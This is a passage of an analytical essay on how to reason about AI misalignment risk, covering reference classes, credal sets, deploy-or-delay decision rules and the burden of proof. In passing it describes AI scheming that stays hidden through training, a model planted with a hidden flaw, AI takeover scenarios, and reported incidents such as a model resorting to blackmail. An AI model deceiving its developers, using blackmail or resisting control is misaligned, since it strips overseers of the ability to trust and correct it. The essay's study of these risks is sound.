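2. The result was a species that mostly doesn't care about this standard. People enjoy sex and use condoms.
3. Training an AI by gradient descent resembles natural selection, because both blindly adjust something internal until the outward behavior is good.
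4. So an AI will probably end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for, and this will show once it has the power to get what it wants.

They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument from evolution, which Boudry and Friederich examine in *The Selfish Machine*. He expects AIs themselves to undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for survival and dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares need evolution only as a precedent for training.

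### One case, scored two ways

If the argument from evolution is treated as statistical, its reference class is processes that selected hard for one thing and produced a general intelligence. Yudkowsky has called human evolution "the only case we know about", so the class has one member, which he counts as a failure.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a probability. For someone who starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely,

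P(next case succeeds) = (successes so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

With no successes in one case, this gives a 1/3 probability of success. One failure therefore raises the probability of failure only from 1/2 to 2/3, which is far from making success "vanishingly unlikely". Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to get their confidence from the count. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, they say that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. Most of their confidence has to come from that general claim, which evolution illustrates.

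Critics also dispute whether the one case was a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts it as a success, because intelligence greatly increased the number of humans and so the number of copies of their genes. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that if the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so humans can't have betrayed them, though it allows that one can restate the argument by treating fitness as a score that training optimizes.

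If human evolution counts as a success, Laplace's rule gives the next case a 2/3 chance of success instead of 1/3. The same facts can be counted either way, depending on whether success means that humans want to spread their genes or that they have done so. The first criterion seems closer to the worry about AI, since an AI that serves its developers only by accident may stop when it gets new options. Birth rates in many rich countries are too low to maintain the population, which suggests that the result under the second criterion could also change.

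### Which class does a case belong to?

The English logician John Venn described the general problem in the 19th century. Everything has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption. Estimates of Smith's chance of living to 61 differ widely depending on whether they use records of Englishmen, 50-year-olds or people with consumption. In the 20th century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class and advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

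Suppose a traveler wants to know how likely her flight tomorrow is to leave late, and finds these (invented) records:

| Class | Flights | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same airline | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Same airport in winter | 5,000 | 1,750 | 35% |
| First departures of the day | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| All three | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Her flight belongs to all four classes, and all four percentages are correct. She can't predict the small class from the large ones, because flights with all three features could always or never be late without noticeably changing the larger totals. The small class fits her flight best, but four flights are too few to rely on.

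This looks like a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the other main interpretations have versions of it too:

- On the classical interpretation, probability is the share of equally possible cases. The answer then depends on how someone divides up the cases, as it did with van Fraassen's cubes.
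- On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. Someone still has to choose the evidence and the language, as with Solomonoff's prior.
- On the propensity interpretation, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. The set-up could be "a flight by this airline" or "this aircraft, with this crew, in this fog".
- On the subjective interpretation, probability is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, the traveler avoids the problem, but she may believe anything from 1% to 99%. If her beliefs also have to match known frequencies, she must choose which frequency.

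Hájek calls the interpretations of probability that escape the reference class problem "no-theory theories", because they leave unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. He thinks part of the problem disappears if we treat all probabilities as conditional. A flight can then have a 20% chance of delay given its airline and a 10% chance given that it is the day's first departure, without contradiction. But the traveler still needs a single probability for the flight, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), which builds on his argument, says the real difficulty is understanding which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs.

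### Four precedents for training an AI

People who reject evolution as the precedent for AI training have proposed at least three others. Each matches the AI in dispute in some respects and not in others:

| Precedent | Adjusts the mind directly | Someone chooses what to reward | Result outgrew the process | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Learning in a human lifetime | yes | partly | no | billions |
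| Animal breeding | no | yes | no | many |
| Today's AI systems | yes | yes | not so far | many |
| The AI in dispute | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

"Outgrew" means that the result became able to defeat whatever shaped it, as people can defeat natural selection with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares care most about this column, where evolution is the only match, while their critics care most about the first two, where evolution doesn't match at all.

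Quintin Pope made the main case against using evolution as the reference class in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He argues that natural selection adjusted genes rather than values. Genes build a brain that learns and the circuits that reward it, and the brain then acquires values from experience. Once we know how a person learns, what their brain rewards and what environment they grew up in, knowing about evolution adds nothing to what we can infer about their values. SGD, by contrast, adjusts the network itself, much as learning adjusts the brain.

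Pope adds that natural selection could not have made people value genetic fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so none of them could value it, and selection can't favor a trait that nobody has. Language models do have concepts of what their developers want. Natural selection's failure is poor evidence about a learner that has the relevant concept, although, as Bensinger's side points out, having a concept doesn't mean caring about it.

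Someone who reasons from how humans learn within a lifetime would expect an AI's values to resemble whatever earned it rewards. Pope gives the example that a person who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without them, even after gaining great power. He doesn't claim that people want reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family.

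In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) use the same precedent to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that "you do get what you train for". A child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too.

The example changes the culture but keeps the same kind of brain, including any tendency to adopt the norms of one's group. AI training changes both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that even in an environment exactly like ours, SGD would not produce minds like ours.

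The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify a brain in detail, while SGD can adjust every parameter of a network. Barnett and colleagues infer that SGD gives developers finer control, so behavior should follow training more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that SGD is less likely to produce real honesty or friendship. They argue that the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so a simple way to build people who looked like good friends was to build people who really were good friends. A network has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can more easily look like a good friend without being one.

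SGD can produce the wrong goal even though it can adjust every parameter, and it may not learn separate patterns even when it has room for them. The CoinRun agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, because going right produced no error in training for SGD to correct. Training on insecure code made language models give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that SGD often learns general traits instead of separate patterns.

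Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested animal breeding as a precedent for AI training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), because breeders can choose what to select for. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the current range of human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

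*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (January 2026) uses dogs to develop the idea. Over about ten thousand years with people, dogs have acquired strong hormonal responses to human faces and lower baseline levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that SGD should do better because it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations and can give a network concepts that no genome could hold.

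The dog-breeding precedent also gives reason to worry, because breeders select only for traits they notice or care about and can produce others unintentionally. Breeding bulldogs for flat faces, for example, produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The same essay admits that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who love them more than we do.

Today's AI systems can also serve as the reference class. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and AI, a character named Simplicia objects that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. These systems resemble the AI in dispute in how they are trained, and there are more of them every month. Judging by them, training will mostly succeed on familiar kinds of input and sometimes fail on new ones, as it did in CoinRun. But none of them has yet been in a position to overpower its developers.

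### Can an explained case still be evidence?

Pope went further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its safety training doesn't keep up with. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes the sudden jump in human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Before culture, nearly everything an individual learned was lost when it died. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than it would through natural selection. AI developers don't discard almost all of what their systems learn, so an AI can't make a similar jump by suddenly starting to keep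 it.

He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because the company uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from these explosions. In general, he says, if we understand why something happened and the reason doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing the case altogether.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most or almost all reference-class arguments. He doubts that Pope or other skeptics would apply it elsewhere.

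Pope's rule is correct for someone who is certain of the explanation, but few people should be. Suppose someone would put the chance of failure at 50% without considering evolution, and at 67% if the human case counted in full. If they are 80% sure that Pope's explanation is complete and doesn't apply to AI, their probability should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 67% ≈ 53%

So a case can still be evidence after it has been explained, though here the evidence is very weak. The explanation could also come to apply to AI. Agents that pass what they have learned to later agents would have something like a culture, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents were already adopting goals from one another.

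### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with data, which is already hard to apply to the traveler's four flights. For a superhuman AI made by SGD, the narrowest class is empty, so someone has to widen it. Dropping "made by SGD" lets in human evolution, while dropping "superhuman" lets in today's AI systems. Neither class contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

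One commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* concluded that AI has no reference class and started from a roughly 50% probability of doom. This prior applies the principle of indifference to two outcomes, so splitting either outcome into several would change the probability.

**Causal similarity.** The traveler can do better if she knows that first departures are punctual because the aircraft has usually been at the gate all night. If hers has to arrive from another city that morning, she should ignore the 10% figure. Choosing a reference class by causal similarity seems the best of the rules when people know the causes, and it explains why Pope's criticism of the evolution analogy is effective. But using this rule requires a theory of which features matter. Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics agree that SGD has finer control than natural selection, but disagree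 about whether this makes good outcomes more likely.

Combining precedents is also risky. The essay on dogs argues that SGD shares direct adjustment with human learning and chosen rewards with breeding, and should benefit from both. But features don't always combine that simply. The essay itself notes that a little training can cause wild swings in a language model's personality, which people don't seem to show.

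In his 2022 essay, Pope averaged over several reference classes, giving about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics and results in machine learning. He called the estimate "not very deeply considered", and later moved much of the weight to machine learning.

He didn't attach a probability of failure to each source, so suppose these are 20% for human learning, 95% for evolution and 40% for the rest. The average is then

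0.60 × 20% + 0.04 × 95% + 0.36 × 40% ≈ 30%

Someone who swaps the weights on human learning and evolution gets 72%. With averaging, people don't have to pick one class, but they still have to agree on the weights, which is the same dispute in another form. Equal weights don't help, because anyone can split a favorite class into several and count each one.

**Predictive record.** People could instead favor the classes that have predicted best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that this kind of approach works well for someone who makes many predictions at once. The traveler's airline, for example, could test which features of past flights best predicted delays and use them to predict delays across its whole schedule. But the paper says that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, and the first AI able to overpower people would be an individual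 case.

The records so far are also hard to score, because it is much easier to find matches between AI and evolution afterwards than to predict them. An answer to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists such matches. For instance, people who attack AI systems usually win the arms race against those who defend them, and arms races are common in nature.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a list of incidents, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", fits their theory that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is recognizably human behavior. To settle this, both sides would have had to say in advance how probable each kind of incident was.

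Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the good behavior of current AIs as weak evidence. By that reasoning, they say, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. But people know from countless past cases what happens when they eat a coworker's cookies, while nobody knows what a well-behaved AI does once it can overpower everyone. One commenter on their essay similarly argued that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AIs are very capable.

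Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to gain power gradually, with a long stage in which they can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. During that stage, people could compare the predictions from each reference class with what increasingly powerful AIs do, although good behavior wouldn't rule out scheming.

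## Using a set of priors in place of one

Averaging over Pope's reference classes gave a 30% or a 72% chance of failure, depending on the weights, and nobody had good grounds for preferring one set of weights. One response is to keep both numbers by using a credal set, which is a collection of probability functions that together represent one person's uncertainty.

The main argument for credal sets is that a single probability is often more precise than the evidence supports. The statistician Peter Walley wrote in 1991 that beliefs about a claim "should be indeterminate" when there is little evidence about it. The philosopher James Joyce holds that people with ambiguous or incomplete evidence should not assign precise probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes both and argues that they are wrong.

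Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* explains Joyce's view with three urns of 100 marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, so the probability of drawing black is 1/2. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio. The third could hold marbles of any color. If we give each color category equal weight, the probability of drawing black from the third urn could be 1/2 or 1/11, depending on how finely we divide the colors. Joyce thinks any precise probability for the second or third urn goes beyond what we know, so finding the right way to divide the colors wouldn't solve the problem.

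The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about everything, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. (Joyce credits the comparison to Elga, who is also one of the best-known critics of credal sets.)

### Updating every prior at once

Suppose someone's priors for "the AI's goals are dangerous" run from 0.05 to 0.95. They then see evidence that is 10 times as probable if the goals are dangerous as if they aren't. They apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately, and do so again if they find a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength:

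| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Posterior | After a second piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 190 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |

The gap between the lowest and highest probability shrinks from 0.90 to 0.65 and then to 0.16. So people can disagree widely at the start and still come close to agreement, provided the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses. Good behavior in training doesn't distinguish a schemer from an AI with the intended goal, so a credal set for those two hypotheses stays the same width no matter how long training lasts.

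A set that spans everything between 0 and 1 has a worse problem, because even strong evidence never narrows it. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a prior of p becomes

posterior = 10p / (1 + 9p)

Any posterior r between 0 and 1 comes from the prior r / (10 − 9r), which also lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore in the set. For example, a posterior of 0.5 comes from a prior of 1/11, and a posterior of 0.01 from a prior of about 0.001. The updated set still contains every probability. This remains true if 0 and 1 themselves are removed, and also with more evidence, since there is always a prior extreme enough to cancel it. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

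Joyce accepts belief inertia in some cases, such as a coin we know nothing about. Walley was also untroubled by it. He regarded the full range as a trivial model of complete ignorance and pointed out that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that having no relevant evidence doesn't justify the full range, partly because using it can make learning impossible.

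Walley's remedy works, but the results depend on how low the priors in the set go. If the lowest prior is 0.001, six pieces of evidence that each favor danger by 10 to 1 raise it to about 0.999. If the lowest prior is one in a billion, the same evidence raises it only to about 0.001. Someone has to choose the lowest prior before the evidence arrives.

Vallinder thinks the problem is far more general than Joyce realizes. If a person's set must contain every prior that the evidence permits, then someone with little evidence must include nearly every prior, and almost none of their beliefs can ever narrow. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) answers that a large class of credal sets doesn't have this problem. Both could be right, because Vallinder's argument is about which sets someone with Joyce's motivation may start from.

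### White's coin

Roger White, another philosopher, objects that credal sets can also get wider when someone learns something. In his example, you know nothing about whether a statement X is true, but White does. He takes a fair coin, writes the true statement ("X" or "not X") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the markings that show which side is which. He tosses the coin, and you see it land with "X" facing up.

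Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin has landed heads if X is true, because "X" is then on the heads side, and tails if X is false. The probability of heads therefore now equals your probability for X. If that ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, the probability of heads now does too, a widening called dilation.

White finds this absurd for two reasons. Seeing a statement you know nothing about seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. And you would have ended up with the same wide range if you had seen "not X", so you knew in advance that you would give up your precise 1/2. Bas van Fraassen proposed that your beliefs now should match what you expect to believe later, which suggests that you should never have had the 1/2.

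Joyce answers by looking at the individual priors. Seeing "X" is irrelevant to heads only for someone who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Someone who gives X a probability of 0.9 should raise their probability of heads to 0.9 after seeing "X" and lower it to 0.1 after seeing "not X". The two results therefore lead to different sets of beliefs, even though the sets cover the same range. Each prior also satisfies van Fraassen's principle. In this example, the new probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely and average to the original 1/2.

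Dilation seems less absurd in a practical case. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to plant a hidden flaw in a model, and an auditor's tool then gives a high reading. The auditor doesn't know whether the tool gives high readings for flawed models or for sound ones. If the auditor's probability that high readings mean a flaw ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, the reading changes the probability of a flaw from 1/2 to that same range. The range describes the auditor's position fairly, since the reading could be strong evidence either way.

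Dilation still has a drawback. Before the reading, the auditor would have taken any bet on a flaw at better than even odds, but afterward they may refuse such a bet. In standard decision theory, roughly speaking, free information is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that dilation undermines this result to some extent, though some philosophers think they can preserve part of it.

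### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is about how anyone could act on a credal set. He imagines that you are offered two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that both are coming, learn nothing about the weather in between, and care only about money.

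Taking both bets earns $5 whatever happens, so it can't make sense to refuse both. Nobody with a single probability of rain would do so, because bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. At least one is therefore always worth taking. But suppose your probability runs from 10% to 80%. Each bet then has a positive expected value under some of your priors and a negative one under others, so it seems that you may refuse either bet. You may therefore refuse both and give up a certain $5.

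Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all:

- You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. Then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. If your evidence is too vague for a precise probability, it is also too vague for a precise price.
- Refusing bet A could narrow your range to the priors that agree with refusing. By the same rule, deciding to wear a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain.
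- You could plan to take bet B if you refuse bet A. But when bet B arrives, it has the same possible payoffs whether or not you refused bet A, and money is all you care about. Elga doesn't see why the earlier refusal should matter.

Elga's original argument was too strong. Other philosophers found a rule for credal sets that does forbid refusing both bets, as he acknowledged in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this rule gives odd results in other cases, and that permitting both refusals is legitimate. Isaac Levi, an early defender of credal sets, had already accepted that both refusals are permissible.

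Credal sets could describe beliefs correctly even if there is no good rule for acting on them. But a developer who has to decide whether to release an AI also needs such a rule.

### Delay or deploy?

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing with a credal set. Three of them are:

- **Worst-case expectation** (also called Γ-maximin). For each option, find the lowest expected value that any prior in the set gives it. Choose the option for which this value is highest.
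- **E-admissibility.** An option is permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set.
- **Maximality.** An option is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every prior in the set.

Suppose a developer can deploy a system now or delay it to look for problems. The probability d that its goals are dangerous runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The values below are invented, with 100 as the best outcome and 0 as the worst, and the table includes a third option, releasing the system to a few users:

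| Option | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value at d = 0.05 | Expected value at d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 100 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| Delay | 20 | 80 | 23 | 77 |
| Limited release | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With only the first two options, the worst-case rule chooses delay, because 23 is more than 5. E-admissibility and maximality permit either option, since deploying is better if d is below 0.5 and delaying is better if d is above 0.5. E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options.

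When the limited release is added as an option, the three rules give different answers. Under the worst-case rule, the limited release is now the best choice, because its value never falls below 45. E-admissibility forbids it, because for every value of d either deploying or delaying is worth at least 50. Maximality permits all three options, because neither deploying nor delaying beats the limited release under every prior.

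The worst-case rule has therefore chosen an option that isn't the best under any prior in the set. Troffaes gives a similar example of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The worst-case rule selects a bet with a guaranteed payoff, although that bet isn't the best choice for any probability in the range. This is sensible for someone who mainly wants protection, but harder to defend for someone who thinks that one of the priors is right and doesn't know which.

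Evidence can make the rules agree. After the first piece of evidence in the earlier table, d runs from 0.34 to 0.995 and none of the verdicts change. After the second, it runs from 0.84 to 0.9995, delaying is best under every prior, and all three rules choose it. (Higher stakes can do the same, because a large enough loss from a dangerous AI makes delay the best option even at d = 0.05.)

The permissive rules also have a version of Elga's problem. Suppose the developer delays for a month, which costs money, and neither learns nor fixes anything. The range for d is still 0.05 to 0.95, so deploying is still permissible. If the developer then deploys, each decision was permissible when they made it, but they have done worse than if they had deployed at once, whether or not the system is dangerous.

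### One cent against a billion dollars

The betting argument came up in the May 2026 LessWrong discussion about whether counting possible minds is like choosing a map projection. The essay's author had said that nobody should assign 50/50 odds when they know so little about how an AI's goals will arise, and that this ignorance might be Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability can express.

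A critic answered with a hypothetical bet in which you live in a separate reality where superintelligent AI can't affect you, but you will find out what it did in ours. You receive a billion dollars if the AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. The critic wrote that refusing seems absurd and that anyone who accepts has an implied probability distribution.

Accepting the bet shows only that a person's probabilities of survival aren't all extremely low. The bet risks one cent for a possible billion dollars, so it has a positive expected value if the probability of survival is above about one in 100 billion. A person whose probability of survival runs from 0.05 to 0.95 would accept, as would someone with a single probability of 0.3 or 0.0001. The bet does create a difficulty for someone who claims complete ignorance and follows the worst-case rule. Their set includes a survival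 probability of 0, so they would have to turn it down.

The critic would need to vary the price of a bet to find out whether someone has a single probability. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI doesn't kill everyone. A person who gives that outcome a probability of 0.3 buys the ticket for anything under $30 and sells it for anything over $30. A person who insists on an expected gain under every prior from 0.05 to 0.95 buys below $5, sells above $95, and neither buys nor sells in between.

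The author's reply fits the second pattern. They admitted having some implied distribution, but said they might refuse bets at near-even odds and become more willing as the odds moved further from even. They also said they hadn't thought much about this and weren't sure they endorsed it. The critic could still follow Elga and offer pairs of bets inside the gap, which is a better objection than the billion-dollar bet.

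### Englander and Yudkowsky on model uncertainty

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes a conversation in which Aryeh Englander asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how he could be so confident of disaster. Yudkowsky answered that a good outcome is like a Moon landing or a winning lottery ticket, so uncertainty doesn't move the odds toward 50/50. He said that the less people can trust arguments about the future, the more they should expect the solar system to end up in a random configuration, almost none of which contain humans. He offered this as an intuition pump, not a complete argument.

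Englander accepted that uncertainty within Yudkowsky's model needn't lower the risk, but he was asking about uncertainty over whether the model is right. Other researchers have models that imply much less risk, and some of them think comparing AI to a rocket is a mistake. He argued that if they might be right, the overall estimate should come down.

As arithmetic, this is correct. Suppose Yudkowsky's model implies a 99% chance of disaster and a rival implies 20%. Someone who gives his model a weight of 80% should expect disaster with a probability of

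0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 83%

To stay above 95%, they would have to give the rival a weight of only about 5%.

Yudkowsky replied with another analogy, in which people are trying to build the first flying machine and many of them have different theories about why it should fly easily. Recruiting more optimists wouldn't make it fly. He said every hard problem attracts people who don't see the difficulty, so anyone who grows more optimistic because such people exist could never notice that a situation was really bad.

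Yudkowsky is saying, in terms of Bayes' rule, that optimists would turn up whether or not the problem is hard, so their presence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That seems right, and it is a good objection to giving every model equal weight. With equal weights, one pessimist at 99% and one optimist at 20% average about 60%, but with nine such optimists the average falls to 28%. But Englander had said that the models should be weighted and that random optimists shouldn't count. If the likelihood ratio is 1, a rival model keeps the weight justified by the arguments for it, and Yudkowsky didn't show that this weight is below 5%.

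His default also needs a defense. We know a lottery ticket's chances because we know how many tickets there are and that each is equally likely to be drawn. Talking about a random configuration of the solar system requires a similar assumption about arrangements of matter, and Englander was partly asking whether to trust that kind of model.

A credal set would give neither Englander nor Yudkowsky what he wanted. If it contains both models, the probability of disaster ranges from 20% to 99%. Englander gets a lower bound well below Yudkowsky's figure, but no moderate estimate. Yudkowsky gets a rule that optimists can't exploit, because adding optimistic priors to the set never raises the worst-case value of deploying. But pessimists can exploit it, since adding a single extreme prior can lower that value arbitrarily far.

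### Which priors belong in the set?

A credal set can include the probabilities that result from several ways of dividing up the possibilities. In CoinRun, equal weights gave "get the coin" a probability of 1/2, 1/4 or 3/4, depending on which goal, if either, was split into three. A set that runs from 1/4 to 3/4 shows this dependence, which is better than picking one of the three numbers.

But the list can have more than three goals. The probability of "get the coin" falls to 1/100 if "go right" is split into 99 goals, and rises to 99/100 if "get the coin" is split that way instead. If every possible list contributes a prior, the set spreads out toward 0 and 1, which leads to belief inertia. The set of all probability functions doesn't depend on how the possibilities are described, so it avoids puzzles like Bertrand's chords, but someone who starts with it learns nothing from evidence. Bradley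 argues that other credal sets can avoid both problems, and he offers a solution to van Fraassen's cube factory.

A probability range that suits a broad category of goals also can't carry over to every specific goal within it. A range of 0.05 to 0.95 seems reasonably cautious for "the AI's goals are human-like". It can't apply to each of 100 mutually exclusive goals, because the lower bounds would add up to 5 and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The critic in the May 2026 discussion made a related point by asking whether anyone would give even odds to an AI that spends its time building anime catgirls.

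A credal set also doesn't add possibilities that nobody has thought of. Its priors normally all cover the same list of possibilities and differ only in the weights they assign. If the list includes human-like motives and arbitrary goals but leaves out fitness-seekers, every prior in the set leaves them out too.

Joyce would admit exactly the priors compatible with the evidence, which leaves open what counts as compatible. White suggested that only known chances can justify a precise probability, and that otherwise the range should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Joyce's counterexample is an urn containing coins with every sort of bias, where for each coin that favors heads there is another that favors tails equally strongly. A coin drawn from the urn could have any bias, yet the probability of heads is clearly 1/2.

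Vallinder revises White's rule to allow for this case, but doubts that the revised rule covers every case. In his example, he knows that his friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight seems too low and 0.9 too high, although Vallinder has no information about chances. He concludes that people who use credal sets must accept that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective, and so lose much of their advantage over people who pick one prior.

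Priors about AI goals are like those about Jakob's dinner, but people disagree far more about which are too high or too low. Suppose the developer in the earlier example treats Belrose and Pope's 0.1% and Carlsmith's 25% as the lowest and highest reasonable values of d. Deploying is then best under every prior in the set, so all three rules select it. If the developer adds a prior of 99% to the set, the worst-case rule selects the limited release instead, and the other two rules permit delay.

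## Who bears the burden of proof

If nobody can say which priors are reasonable, it is tempting to let one side's view stand until the other side proves its case. In the dispute about AI goals, each side puts the burden of proof on the other.

### One map of a distant planet

In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Richard Ngo complains that the classic arguments for AI risk are about which minds and goals are possible, and fall far short of showing which ones training is likely to produce. A commenter defended the arguments by comparing the problem to guessing what the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way looks like. The commenter said that we know nothing about the planet's surface but can be very confident that it doesn't match one particular map (apparently a map of Earth). The commenter granted that nature doesn't pick planets at random from all possible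 maps, and that the only such planet we have observed does match this one, but thought these facts hardly matter because a single map is such a tiny part of what is possible.

The commenter thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom had shown that AI goals were in a similar, though perhaps less extreme, position. Anyone who claims that AI will be fine by default would therefore bear the burden of proof.

Ngo called this circular. He wrote that nobody understands the space of possible goals well enough to say that everything outside a very small region leads to disaster. In his view, it looks that way only to someone who already assumes that goals are normally unbounded (there is always more to get) and consequentialist (only results count). Some people think mathematical theorems about rational choice support this assumption, but Ngo said nobody had answered the critics of that argument. The commenter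 didn't think their own reasoning was circular, but admitted there was a good chance that Ngo was right.

The commenter had earlier offered some evidence about the space of goals. People had tried hard to describe a harmless goal for a superintelligence, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, and every attempt had turned out to be dangerous once they worked through the details. Ngo answered that he could have the strawberry goal himself without causing a catastrophe, and that people had only failed to express it as a simple function that a machine could safely maximize. He added that nobody knows how to build a simple function of that kind into an AI either, so he saw no reason to treat unbounded goals as the norm.

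The commenter then asked Ngo to imagine waking up in a giant robot's body on a planet of rather stupid aliens, who tell him to put a berry on a plate. Instead of obeying, he would take over their computers and rescue his friends on Earth. This seems true, but only because he already has friends on Earth and other large goals, so the example doesn't show what an agent would do if it mainly wanted to move the berry.

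The planet comparison is persuasive because almost any sensible prior gives one exact map a negligible probability. "Mostly ocean" is a much broader possibility, so nobody could be equally confident in ruling it out. We therefore need to know whether "safe" is more like the exact map or more like the ocean. Suppose a safe AI needs 20 features, and training produces each one half the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million. If it needs only two, the chance is one in four. If it needs all 20 but training produces each one 97% of the time, the chance is about 54%.

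Ngo's reply about cars, which he took from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, concerns that last case. Almost all the ways of putting together a car would leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars people build.

The commenter's other comparison was meant to avoid this reply. Someone is about to roll a die with many symbols on it, and you know the die is loaded. At first you think one symbol is bad, and then you learn that all but one are bad. If the die has 20 sides and you have no idea which of them the loading favors, your probability of a bad result should rise from 5% to 95%. This is correct, but in the case of AI, the people loading the die are trying to make it land on the safe symbol. If you think there is a 50% chance that they have completely succeeded, and you have no idea which symbol the loading favors if they haven't, your probability of a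 bad result should be 0.5 × 95%, or 47.5%.

That is still alarming, and Ngo agreed that people were right to become more worried when they heard the classic arguments. He objected to how much more worried some of them became, citing Yudkowsky's estimate of a near-zero chance of success. The commenter thought there was a 50% chance that people had gone too far.

### Thorstad's opposite demand

The commenter who suggested that Bensinger restate his argument about random plans granted that human data might give networks somewhat human biases, but still put the burden of proof on the optimists.

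Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who worry that AI might disempower humanity. He argues that the claim that many AIs would go that far is strong, so it needs a correspondingly strong argument. He also thinks the level of concern among governments and donors needs better support than it has, partly because the same effort could go to poverty, global health or climate change. As signs of that concern, he mentions the international summit that Britain held in 2023, more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit), and an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed.

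A claim that says more is indeed harder to establish. Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe in six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AIs that pursue goals.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
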